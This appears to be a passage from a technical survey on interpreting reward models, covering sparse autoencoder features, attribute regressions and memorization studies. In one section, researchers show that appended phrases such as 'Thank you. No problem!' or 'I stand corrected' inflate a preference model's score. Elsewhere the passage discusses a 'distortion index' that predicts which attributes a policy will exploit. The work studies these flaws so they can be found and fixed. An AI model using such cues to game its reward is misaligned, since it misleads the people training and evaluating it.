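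The cosines are hard to interpret because confidence and hedging, which are nearly opposites, both have positive cosines of similar size. The contrasting texts for each concept probably also differ in something else that Skywork rewards, such as completeness. The supposed length direction in the toy model at the start had the same problem. Skywork could therefore have a cosine of 0.34 for agreement without rewarding agreement. Nadaf suggests removing the agreement direction from the head but has not tried it.

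In a separate test on two pairs of texts, both models strongly penalized sycophantic answers. Nadaf reconciles this with the agreement result by proposing that Skywork rewards substantive agreement and penalizes flattery. The test's effect size is Cohen's d, here the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the changes. With only two pairs, d depends mostly on how similar the two changes are. Changes of −1.0 and −1.2 give a d of −7.8, while larger changes of −1 and −3 give only −1.4. The reported values of −5.82 for Skywork and −11.92 for ArmoRM are therefore a poor measure of how strong the penalty is.

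The other bias tests used between one and three pairs. On two pairs, Skywork penalized a confident tone (−2.08) and ArmoRM rewarded it (2.40). Fein and colleagues, with far more data, found that Skywork's later models penalize hedged answers, which suggests the opposite preference. The two Skywork series may differ, since Skywork changed its training data between them, but two pairs are too few to tell. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs per attribute for any serious claim. The library also calculates a "distortion index" meant to predict which attributes a policy will exploit. Nadaf has proposed a test of the index but has not run it.

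## Sparse autoencoder features in reward models

Nadaf's concept directions start from a list of attributes, so they can't reveal an attribute that isn't on the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from a model's activations alone, and the analyst then works out what each one responds to. An analyst could use these directions to break a reward model's score down into contributions from features that a person can name.

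### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

The individual entries of an activation are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trace this to superposition, in which a network can represent more features than an activation has entries by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Overlapping features interfere with each other, so this works only if few are active at once. An SAE is trained to find a set of directions of which only a few are active at a time.

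It is a network with one hidden layer. Its encoder turns an activation h into M numbers, where M is usually several times the length of h:

f = ReLU(W(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

W is a learned matrix, b_dec and b_enc are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + b_dec

Each decoder vector dᵢ is a direction in the space of activations, and fᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present. Training minimises

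|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second penalises feature activations, so that only a few features are active for any one text. Without this penalty, a large dictionary could reconstruct the model's activations in many ways, most of which a reader could not interpret. Developers usually fix the length of each decoder vector at one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. TopK SAEs, a common variant, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest feature activations.

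### From a feature to the score

At the last layer, the head computes w · h + b. Writing h as the reconstruction plus an error e gives

r = f₁(w · d₁) + … + f_M(w · d_M) + w · b_dec + b + w · e

Feature i therefore contributes its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with w. That dot product is the same for every response, so an analyst can rank the whole dictionary by it without running the reward model. Suppose three features are active on a response:

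| Term | Activation fᵢ | w · dᵢ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Politeness | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Web address | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Constants | | | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction error | | | 0.2 |
| Score | | | 1.0 |

The formula is exact if the SAE reads the vector that enters the head. If it reads the residual stream before the final normalisation, each contribution also depends on the stream's overall magnitude.

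At earlier layers the formula does not give a feature's effect, because later layers still process the feature. Like component E in the patching example, a feature at right angles to w could have a large effect even though the formula would assign it none.

An analyst can measure the effect of a feature in an earlier layer by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation and letting the forward pass continue. This leaves the reconstruction error in place, so poor reconstruction can't cause the change in score. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses this kind of ablation on language models and repeats it with the same number of random features as a control. Multiplying fᵢ by the dot product of dᵢ with the gradient of the score gives an estimate of the effect with less computation. At the last layer this gradient is w, which gives the formula above.

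Shortcuts for choosing features can greatly overstate their effects. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected features in four public language models by the size of their coefficients, then changed each feature slightly. For the median feature in each model, the coefficient was more than a hundred times the effect per unit of change.

Even at the last layer, an SAE with a small reconstruction error can lose a large part of the score. Suppose the activation is (10, 1), with w = (0, 1) and b = 0, so the score is 1. An SAE that returns (10, 0) recovers 99% of the activation's squared length but loses the entire score. The ordinary loss penalizes errors equally in all directions, so training does not prioritize preserving the score.

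Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, add a term for it to the loss:

λ(w · h − w · ĥ)²

This makes errors along w matter more than errors in other directions. They applied their SAE to a reward function they had inferred from a policy's behavior, so its features describe that reconstruction. The reconstruction correlated with the original reward at 0.89 or more, but the original may still respond to things that the reconstruction misses.

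SAEs may work worst at the layer where the formula holds. In the small language model that Cunningham and colleagues tested, SAE features were much easier to interpret than the alternatives in early layers but barely easier in the final one. The researchers suggest that late features may be more complex, or that the best way to understand them is by their effect on the output.

### Features before and after tuning

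In 2023, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues made an early attempt to connect SAE features with reward. They examined policies, rather than reward models, for traces of the reward the policies were trained with. In one experiment, they tuned small Pythia language models with a reward that added up word values from a sentiment lexicon, so the researchers knew the true reward exactly. Positive words such as "happy" have positive values in this lexicon.

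Marks and colleagues picked the layers whose parameters had changed most in tuning and trained two SAEs of different sizes on each, for both the base model and the tuned one. Because the features an SAE learns vary between training runs, they kept only those that appeared in both SAEs. They then had GPT-4 describe these features and added up the absolute values of the lexicon's scores for the words in the descriptions. The total was higher for the tuned model at all three model sizes.

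In a second experiment, Marks and colleagues tuned the 70-million-parameter model to write positive film reviews. GPT-4's descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films for 21 of 50 features in the tuned model and 13 of 50 in the base model. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Marks and colleagues also doubt that a quarter of the sampled features in a general language model are specific to film opinions. All the sample texts were film reviews, so GPT-4 may have described a feature for negative opinions as one for negative opinions about films.

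### Features that move a preference model's score

In 2024, two researchers trained SAEs on a preference model (another name for a reward model). The model was a version of GPT-J, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They trained the SAEs on six layers between layer 2 and layer 20, learning about 32,000 features at each. They then used the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest score gaps to look for features that affected the model's scores. Ablating every feature would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients and ablated only the 300 features with the largest estimates, one at a time.

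One feature responded to "I don't know". Removing this feature from a chosen response raised the score from 4.79 to 6.02, while the rejected response's score stayed the same because the feature was inactive there. Other features lowered the score for repeated text and for parts of web addresses. Several features for thanks and polite replies raised the score, as did several for admitting a mistake.

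The researchers used these features to write responses that scored higher than they should. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct statement about the capital of France raised its score considerably, although the user had not thanked the assistant. Adding "You're right" and "I stand corrected" also raised scores on several different questions. Ablating the features for thanks removed much, but not all, of the gain from the added phrase. For web addresses, ablating the five most important features still left a large gap in score between an answer with a made-up address and one with an irrelevant fact.

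This is better evidence than a list of labels because the text edits show that the phrases affect the score, and the ablations show that the named features carry part of that effect. The rest must depend on features that the search missed or on information that the SAE fails to capture.

Readers of the analysis raised three objections:

- Some found the features surprisingly superficial and asked whether SAEs can find only simple features or whether the model really was that crude. The researchers blamed the model and its data. The preference labels were inconsistent, and even on its own training pairs the model separated chosen from rejected responses by only 1.36 points on average, a gap that corresponds to a predicted preference of 80%.
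- The invented examples may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case they show a lack of robustness without showing how the model scores normal responses. The researchers agreed that this was probably true of the thanks example.
- Simply reading high-scoring responses, guessing at a pattern and editing the text to test it might have revealed the same cues. AI companies already do this. The researchers answered that features suggest hypotheses and also warn the analyst when an edit changes more than intended, for instance when shortening a response removes its final punctuation.

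The last reply is reasonable, but the researchers did not run the comparison. Wang and colleagues later found the reward for triple spaces using only text and scores, which suggests that the simpler approach is a strong competitor.

### Using safety features to choose preference labels

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to sort preference data. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs of safe and unsafe responses, then trained a TopK SAE on the activations three quarters of the way through the network. The SAE had 16,384 features, up to 64 of which could be active at once.

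To find features related to safety, they added up each feature's activation at the ends of sentences, separately for chosen responses (hᵢ⁺) and rejected ones (hᵢ⁻), and calculated

sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

where C is the average of hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ over all features. The constant keeps rare features from dominating. If C is 40, a feature with totals of 90 and 30 gets 0.38, while one with totals of 2 and 0 gets only 0.05, instead of the 1 it would get without C. GPT-4o then rated the highest-ranked features for their relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 with the top rating.

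These 32 features are used to give every preference pair a safety score, which is high if the chosen response has more of the safe features and fewer of the unsafe ones per token than the rejected response. In one pair, which scored 5.88, the user asked for a man's credit card details, and the chosen response refused while the rejected one claimed to provide them. Another pair scored −2.28 because its chosen response explained how to use someone's personal information undetected and its rejected response advised against it.

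Shi and colleagues flipped the labels of the pairs with the highest safety scores and trained new reward models on the altered data. They compared this with flipping random pairs, the pairs with the largest reward gap, and pairs chosen using GPT-4o-mini's ratings. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for the 1-billion-parameter model, which started at 92.3% on safety and 89.4% on chat.

| Pairs selected by | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
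|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 93.2% | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| Reward gap | 89.9% | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.3% | 91.9% | 76.8% |
| SAE safety features | 83.1% | 71.8% | 91.3% |

Flipping about 500 labels lowered safety accuracy by 9 points. With 5% of labels flipped, the SAE features reduced safety accuracy the most and did not reduce chat accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The effect also persisted across different layers, dictionary sizes, numbers of features and sparsity levels, with safety accuracy between 63% and 80% when 5% of labels were flipped.

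The reverse operation had a smaller effect. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. Removing random pairs instead left the smaller model's accuracy between 91.2% and 93.0%, so some of the improvement may be noise.

The flipping result is strong evidence that the features encode differences in safety. It doesn't show that the original reward model used those features to produce its scores, because the damage came from retraining new models on altered labels. A simple safety probe fitted to the same activations might select much the same pairs, but Shi and colleagues did not test one.

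A small test measured the effect on the score itself. Multiplying the activation of one safety feature by five raised the scores of chosen responses by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. This shows that the feature can affect the score, but the test included no comparison with a random feature. The tiny change on chat is unsurprising, since multiplying an inactive feature's activation by five still gives zero.

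### Scoring through features by design

An SAE added to a finished reward model always leaves some error. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by building the SAE into the reward model, which they call SARM. They train an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using only the last token of each sentence so that the features describe more than single words. They then discard the decoder and all the layers above, attach a linear head to the encoder and train on about 80,000 preference pairs. The score is

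r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ is its learned weight. Nothing comes between the features and the score, so the contributions are exact. In the version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, at most 192 of 65,536 features contribute to any one score.

The features may change meaning during preference training, even though the sum is exact. Zhang and colleagues freeze the encoder but keep training the layers below it, so the encoder receives different activations from those it was trained on. They labeled the features after preference training, which helps, but they did not check whether the features still reconstruct the new activations or remain as easy to interpret.

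On RewardBench 2, this version scored 73.6, the highest score in the paper's comparison. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the same preference dataset, scored 71.8, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. SARM was weaker on factuality, scoring 68.5 against GPT-4.1's 82.9. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the overall score to 68.4, so the SAE training helped. But the comparison did not include a version with an ordinary linear head on the same middle layer, so it doesn't show whether the sparse features themselves raise or lower accuracy.

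Zhang and colleagues also varied the encoder's layer in a 28-layer Llama model. The score rose from 36.2 at layer 7 to 62.5 at layer 14, then changed little (64.2 at layer 21 and 62.9 at layer 28). Nadaf found that Skywork's preference becomes readable along w only near the output. The SARM results show that a network trained to score from its middle layer can do nearly as well as one that scores from the top, which suggests that Nadaf's finding reflects how developers train ordinary reward models with the head at the top.

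An analyst can change SARM's preferences by editing the weights of the head. Zhang and colleagues took the feature most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. The scores of chosen responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the scores of all other responses hardly changed.

This shows that the edit works as intended on the chosen responses to safety prompts, but the comparison group may make it look more selective than it is. That group combines the rejected responses to safety prompts with all responses on every other subject, where the feature is mostly inactive and the edit therefore has little effect. Averaging over the whole group could hide a rise in the scores of the rejected safety responses. A reward model's preference depends on the gap between its scores for the chosen and rejected responses to the same prompt, and Zhang and colleagues don't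 report how the edit changed that gap.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, use published SAEs and leave the language model unchanged. They use one layer's dictionary and select 128 features that are active more often on chosen responses and 128 that are active more often on rejected ones. To score a new response, they take the dot product of its activation with each feature's decoder vector and feed the 256 results to a small network with a hidden layer of 512 units. They train this network on about 1,000 preference pairs, adjusting less than 1% as many parameters as they would in an ordinary reward model.

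SparseRM is less transparent than SARM. Its inputs are dot products with the full activation, so all 256 are normally nonzero, whereas an SAE's own feature activations are mostly zero. The hidden layer can also combine them in complicated ways, and no fixed weight links a feature to the score. Liu and colleagues tested several alternative inputs on Gemma-2-9B, using pairs from two safety datasets and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions:

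| Input to the scoring network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Dot products with random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Dot products with selected decoder vectors | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| The full activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions came within 3 points of the selected ones, and the full activation performed at least as well as the selected directions on every dataset. The features therefore add no accuracy on this kind of test. Liu and colleagues argue that the features help when the model scores text unlike its training data. Policies trained on preference pairs filtered with SparseRM did better than those trained on pairs filtered with the full activation, but only by 0.3 to 1.2 points.

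*SteerRM* (2026) points out that SARM and SparseRM can't explain an existing reward model, and instead edits SAE features inside existing models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses features from a middle layer to detect unstable preferences.

### Whether the labels are tested

A feature is at first identified only by a number, such as 11702. Its label usually comes from a language model, which is given the passages where the feature is most active and describes what they have in common. Cunningham and colleagues also score each label by having a language model use it to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The first five features in one of their dictionaries scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. Predictions from the second label, "actions performed by a subject or object", were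 negatively correlated with the real activations.

Studies of reward models have mostly skipped this step. Shi and colleagues had people rate 500 features for their relevance to safety, and more than 80% of the ratings matched GPT-4o's exactly. But the raters saw the same passages as GPT-4o, so the match shows that GPT-4o reads those passages as people do and leaves untested whether its descriptions hold for other text.

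Shi and colleagues list feature 11702 among the unsafe features, under the name "harmful or unsafe content", because it is more active on rejected responses. But the explanations by GPT-4o and by a human both describe passages about *avoiding* harm. In one example, the rejected response refuses to give tips on an attack in the video game *Dark Souls*. The feature may respond to needlessly cautious refusals, which raters would be right to reject, but for a different reason than harmful content.

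The labels in SARM have similar weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write a brief explanation and rate how consistent the passages were, but did not test the explanations on new text. The feature labeled "ethical considerations" is active on the sentence "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A sentence about reusable code activates the features labeled "calculations and programming" and "general advice". These labels may still capture a general tendency, but an analyst who used the ethics feature to explain a high score could be mistaking the effect of a stock closing line for that of ethical content.

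For SparseRM, Liu and colleagues took their feature labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. They interpreted features labelled "negation or disagreement" and "wrong, untrue remarks" as signs that the model judges correctness. Those features might equally respond to the words people use to correct each other. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) is more careful and doesn't claim that its labelled features cause anything.

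A controlled rewrite would be a much better test. If a feature represents ethical considerations, adding them to a response should activate it, and adding a polite closing should not. Ablating the feature should then remove some of the difference in score between the original response and the one with ethical considerations added. The work on the GPT-J preference model came closest to this, with a handful of examples the researchers wrote themselves.

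### Split features and random baselines

SAEs of different sizes divide the same activations differently. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that larger SAEs contain information that smaller ones miss, but many of the larger SAEs' features are combinations of features from a smaller one, so neither size gives a complete list of basic features.

Feature splitting affects any ranking of what a reward model responds to. Suppose refusing a harmful request adds 2 points to the score. A small SAE might have one refusal feature that adds all 2 points, while a large one might have ten, for weapons, drugs, fraud and so on, each adding 2 points on a tenth of the refusals. Averaged over all refusals, the single feature in the small SAE would contribute 2 points and each feature in the large one 0.2. Refusal could then top the small SAE's ranking and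 be missing from the top of the large one's, although the reward model is the same. Ablating a single feature would have the same problem, and splitting is one possible reason why ablating five web-address features did not close the gap in the GPT-J model.

The sparsity setting can cause errors too. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that an SAE with the wrong number of active features learns incorrect features when the true features are correlated, even in simple ways. Attributes are often correlated in preference data, where longer answers also tend to be more complete. SARM's accuracy barely changed when Zhang and colleagues varied the number of active features from 48 to 240, but accuracy doesn't show whether the SAE learned the correct features at any of these settings.

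In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. On real language models, they compared trained SAEs with versions in which the feature directions or activation patterns were restricted to random values. The restricted versions scored nearly as well as the trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing the model's behavior (0.73 against 0.72).

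A plausible label and a successful edit are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, since features constrained to be partly random can produce both. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) similarly found that the reported advantages of probes built on SAE features disappeared against stronger baselines. It also found that SAE features perform poorly when the type of text changes, which seems to conflict with the claim that SparseRM generalises better because of them. Both results could be right, because SparseRM uses only the feature directions, not the activations. SparseRM's random directions could help settle the question, but Liu and colleagues compared them only on accuracy, not on the resulting policies.

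## Breaking a score into named attributes

A sparse autoencoder finds features that an analyst must then name. An analyst can instead start with named attributes, such as correctness, length and politeness, and write a trained reward model's score as the sum of their contributions plus a remainder. This requires only texts and their scores, so it works even when the model's weights are secret. However, the contributions describe associations, which are easy to mistake for causal effects.

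### Regressing score gaps on attribute gaps

The analyst collects pairs of responses to the same prompts, has people or a language model rate every response on each attribute, and fits

Δr = β₁Δa₁ + β₂Δa₂ + … + β_kΔa_k + ε

where Δr is the first response's score minus the second's, Δaᵢ is the same difference for attribute i, and ε is the remainder. The regression picks the coefficients β that make the squared remainders as small as possible. Suppose it gives 1.5 for correctness and 0.4 for every extra 100 words. If the first response is correct, the second is wrong and the first is 200 words longer, the predicted gap is 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3. If the real gap is 2.6, the remainder is 0.3.

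A coefficient estimates how much the score gap changes when one attribute differs by a unit and the other listed attributes stay the same. To compare attributes with different units, analysts divide each variable by its standard deviation. A standardised coefficient of 0.3 then means that a one-standard-deviation difference in the attribute goes with a 0.3-standard-deviation difference in the score. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) standardises the rewards from three training environments for this reason. Their standard deviations were 0.84, 0.91 and 2.73, so one point of reward was a much smaller difference relative to the spread in the third environment.

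The variance explained, R², is one minus the ratio of the remainder's variance to the variance of the score gaps. It measures how well the listed attributes together predict the gaps.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) applied this procedure to two OpenAssistant reward models built on DeBERTa. The second had also been trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4 Turbo marked 19 attributes as present or absent in each response of 160,800 pairs from that dataset. The regression gave each pair its own constant, which for two responses is equivalent to regressing the difference in their scores on the differences in their attributes.

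The coefficient for harmlessness was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second, while the coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Both regressions used the same texts and labels, so these changes come from differences between the models. But the second model may reward something that accompanies harmless answers in this dataset, such as a certain tone, rather than harmlessness itself.

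### Why a coefficient is not an effect

Suppose a reward model's score depends only on how detailed a response is, and that differences in length and detail correlate at 0.8. A response that is one standard deviation longer is then 0.8 standard deviations more detailed on average, so its score is on average 0.8 standard deviations higher. An analyst who includes length but omits detail will find a standardised coefficient of 0.8 for length, even though lengthening a response without adding detail would not change its score.

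| Attributes in the regression | Coefficient of detail | Coefficient of length | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail and length | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Length only | (not listed) | 0.80 | 64% |
| Imperfect rating of detail, and length | 0.49 | 0.49 | 78% |

The last row shows that listing the right attribute may not be enough. In that row, the ratings of detail correlate with true detail at 0.8, and their errors are unrelated to length. Length still contains information about detail that the ratings miss, so the regression gives length and the ratings the same coefficient. Ratings by people and language models always contain some error, so this problem affects every real decomposition.

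A predictor can have a positive coefficient even when it has no effect on the score. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) predicted a response's score from its own human rating and the rating of another response to the same prompt. The reward model never sees the other response, so that response's rating can't affect the score. The coefficient on that rating was still positive for every model they tested on data where average ratings differ between prompts. A likely reason is that one person's rating is a noisy measure of quality, and the other response's rating adds information about how good responses to that prompt tend to be.

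Nearly duplicate attributes cause a different problem, called collinearity. The regression can barely separate their associations with the score, and small changes in the data can move a large coefficient from one attribute to the other. Analysts measure this with the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − R²ᵢ), where R²ᵢ is the share of attribute i's variance that the other attributes explain. If two attributes have a correlation of 0.98, the factor is about 25, and the standard error of each coefficient is about five times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated.

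Revel and colleagues follow the common practice of dropping attributes with a factor above 5. This stabilises the remaining coefficients, but they may absorb the dropped attribute's association, as the length coefficient did in the second row of the table. The check can't detect an attribute that was never on the list. Even when both attributes are on the list, the correlation of 0.8 in the example gives a factor of only 2.8, which is below the cutoff.

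Interactions can hide an effect completely. If extra length adds a point on open-ended questions and subtracts a point on math problems, a regression on an equal mix of the two could give length a coefficient of zero, even though length affects every score. The analyst can add a term for length multiplied by question type, but 19 attributes already form 171 pairs.

Rewriting a response tests an effect more directly. Revel and colleagues had a small language model change the tone of 1% of their pairs, then examined which changes made the second reward model stop agreeing with the human label. Its agreement fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive the text sounded predicted new disagreements to a statistically significant degree. When the chosen response became less positive, for instance, the odds of a new disagreement rose by 13%. Changes in eloquence were not significant, even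 though eloquence had a coefficient of 0.81 in the regression. This is a reason not to rely on the coefficient alone, but eloquence may still have an effect, since the sample was small and a change in score often leaves the ranking intact.

### Dividing the explained variance

When attributes overlap, their shares of R² depend on the order in which the analyst adds them. In the example, detail explains 100% of the variance if it comes first and length then adds nothing. If length comes first, it explains 64% and leaves 36% for detail. Shapley values, the same averages over orders that can divide a score among tokens, settle this by averaging over both cases:

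share of detail = (100% + 36%) / 2 = 68%

share of length = (64% + 0%) / 2 = 32%

The Shapley shares no longer depend on an arbitrary order, they add up to R², and they stay fairly stable when two attributes are nearly identical. But length receives about a third of the credit for a score it doesn't affect. The ordinary regression was closer to the truth here, because it gave length a coefficient of zero. Shapley shares also can't correct for a missing attribute, so if detail isn't on the list, length receives the full 64%.

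A low R² shows that the attributes, as rated and as combined in the regression, leave much of the score unexplained. The rest could come from attributes that nobody rated, errors in the ratings, interactions, or quirks of the reward model, and the regression can't be used to separate these sources. Even a high R² would not prove that the attributes produce the score.

Using score differences within prompts also leaves out variation between prompts. Across 18 released reward models and judges, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that 45% to 65% of the variance in scores on HelpSteer lay between prompts, compared with 26% for human ratings. Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine the between-prompt part of a score, but that part can still be informative. They used six reward models to select the top 30% of responses from the whole dataset, with and without subtracting each prompt's average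 score on a separate set of responses. Subtracting it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A decomposition of score gaps therefore covers what matters for choosing among responses to one prompt, but misses some of what matters for selecting data across prompts.

### Discovering attributes in preference data

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) derives the attributes from the data instead of using a list written in advance. The method takes a pair of responses, converts each into a text embedding (a vector that summarises the whole text) with a separate OpenAI model, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder with only 32 features, about four of them active for any one pair, learns to reconstruct these differences. GPT-5 then describes each feature after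 reading five pairs on which that feature is strongly active.

A second language model checks the descriptions. On 300 new pairs, it judges which response better fits the description, and Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with its activations. Finally, a logistic regression predicts which response people chose:

P(people choose A) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ)

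where zⱼ is the activation of feature j, ℓ is the difference in word count, and both are standardised. An increase of one standard deviation in zⱼ multiplies the odds that people choose A by e raised to the power of βⱼ.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven preference datasets and measured prediction by AUC, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. A regression on all the features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. The features achieve about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance and 84% of the full embeddings' improvement, so most of the gap between the features and the reward model comes from using embeddings, not from reducing them to a few features.

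These figures apply to subjective questions. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. The method would therefore be a poor way to measure how much correctness contributes to a score.

On LMArena, where users vote between two models' answers, a refusal lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, and formatting such as headings and lists raised it by 19. In the Community Alignment dataset, an emphasis on sustainability lowered it by 34 points. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. Hostility to environmental concerns seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left. Relevance was not one of the measured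 attributes, so the coefficient for sustainability included its effect. A reward model trained on this data could make the same mistake and penalize sustainability even where it is relevant.

These results describe annotators' preferences, because the regression predicts human labels. The reward model serves only as a benchmark for how predictable those labels are. An analyst would have to replace the labels with a reward model's score gaps to decompose that model with this method. Movva and colleagues note that they can't be sure their features cause people's choices, though a model can learn a feature whether or not it causes them.

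One experiment connects the data to a reward model. A reward model trained on LMArena votes chose the safe response in only 8.9% of the safety tests in RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs on which the refusal feature was strongest, and a reward model trained on the corrected data reached 46.2%. Accuracy on the other tests did not change significantly. The feature had identified labels that affect what a reward model learns, but the experiment doesn't show how the trained model computes its scores.

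Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, had trouble reproducing the features. They rebuilt the autoencoder with embeddings from Llama-3.2-1B and tried other embedding models and settings, but many of the features were strongly correlated and had almost identical descriptions. They got more distinct features by also training the autoencoder to predict how reward models handled each pair. Even then, the list for Community Alignment included both "written as narrative paragraphs, not a list" and "written as continuous prose, not a list". A regression on both would divide one preference between them more or less arbitrarily. The original descriptions may still be accurate, since three outside researchers found all 47 of the predictive features they reviewed interpretable, but another team analysing the same dataset may get a different list.

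### Which preferences reward models memorize

Verhoeven and colleagues used named attributes to explain how accurately a reward model predicts each preference pair, which is a different quantity from the score. They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of each of two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. Every pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. For each pair, they calculated

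memorization = average P(chosen beats rejected) when trained on the pair − the same average when not

Memorization is 0.5 if the models give the human choice a probability of 0.9 after training on the pair and 0.4 without it. A small neural network predicted all three quantities from differences in 84 attributes, such as length, emotion and politeness, and from information about the users and the models that wrote the responses. It explained 56% of the variance in the probability after training on the pair for PRISM and 63% for Community Alignment. It explained 39% and 33% of the variance in memorization.

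The strongest predictors suggest that the reward models memorized the wrong pairs. They learned pairs with a large difference in human preference especially well, although these should need the least memorization. This is partly expected on PRISM, because the training loss included the size of the difference. But the same pattern appeared on Community Alignment, where the loss did not include the difference and Verhoeven and colleagues had to estimate it from other users' choices.

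What the reward models memorized also reflected how researchers had built each dataset. PRISM contains responses from 21 language models, and the strongest predictor of memorization was which model wrote the response. The reward models apparently learned to recognize the style of models that people usually prefer, then had to memorize the cases where people chose a less popular model's response. On Community Alignment, they memorized the preferences of users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or topics. The clearest difference was that nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment.

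Length and compliance showed the opposite pattern. On pairs they hadn't seen, the reward models tended to predict that people would choose the longer response or the one that complied with the request. They were accurate when people did so and had to memorize the exceptions, including justified refusals. Attributes related to sycophancy mattered little overall.

The training setup probably exaggerates memorization. Verhoeven and colleagues wanted to study what the models memorize, so they trained for three passes over the data, even though accuracy on unseen pairs was highest after one. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. Verhoeven and colleagues describe the relationships as associations and say that establishing causes would require intervening on the models' internal representations.

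Their results also show that the ranking of attributes depends heavily on how importance is measured. On unseen PRISM pairs, the group of attributes for length and complexity had the second-largest average Shapley value but explained almost none of the variance on its own. An attribute can contribute a lot to a prediction in combination with others even if it is nearly useless alone.

### Building the score from attributes

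A developer can avoid the remainder by computing the score from attributes in the first place. ArmoRM, released in 2024, predicts 19 separate objectives, such as helpfulness, and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt:

r(x, y) = g₁(x)r₁(x, y) + g₂(x)r₂(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x)r₁₉(x, y)

Here rᵢ is the predicted value of objective i and gᵢ is its weight. Two responses to the same prompt have the same weights, so the gap between their scores divides exactly into 19 contributions.

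The changing weights let the model treat prompts differently, which a regression with fixed coefficients can't do. Suppose one response is a point more helpful than another and a point less safe. On a coding question with weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, the first response scores 0.6 higher. On a question about weapons with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it scores 0.4 lower. A regression on an equal mix of such prompts would give weights of about 0.55 and 0.45 and predict a lead of 0.1 on both questions.

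An attribute's name can be inaccurate even when its contribution to the score is exact. ArmoRM computes each objective by applying a separate weight vector to the same final activation. If raters tend to call longer answers more helpful, the helpfulness objective may respond partly to length, and the analyst would have to decompose that objective too. SARM, which computes its score from sparse autoencoder features, has the same weakness, although its features are named only after training.

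*SeekJudge* (2026), a reward for AI agents that operate a computer, uses 200 small decision trees to combine scores on seven dimensions. Each path through a tree tests at most two of the scores, so the model can capture interactions between pairs of dimensions, such as when one dimension matters only if another scores high. But no dimension has a single weight that a reader could look up.

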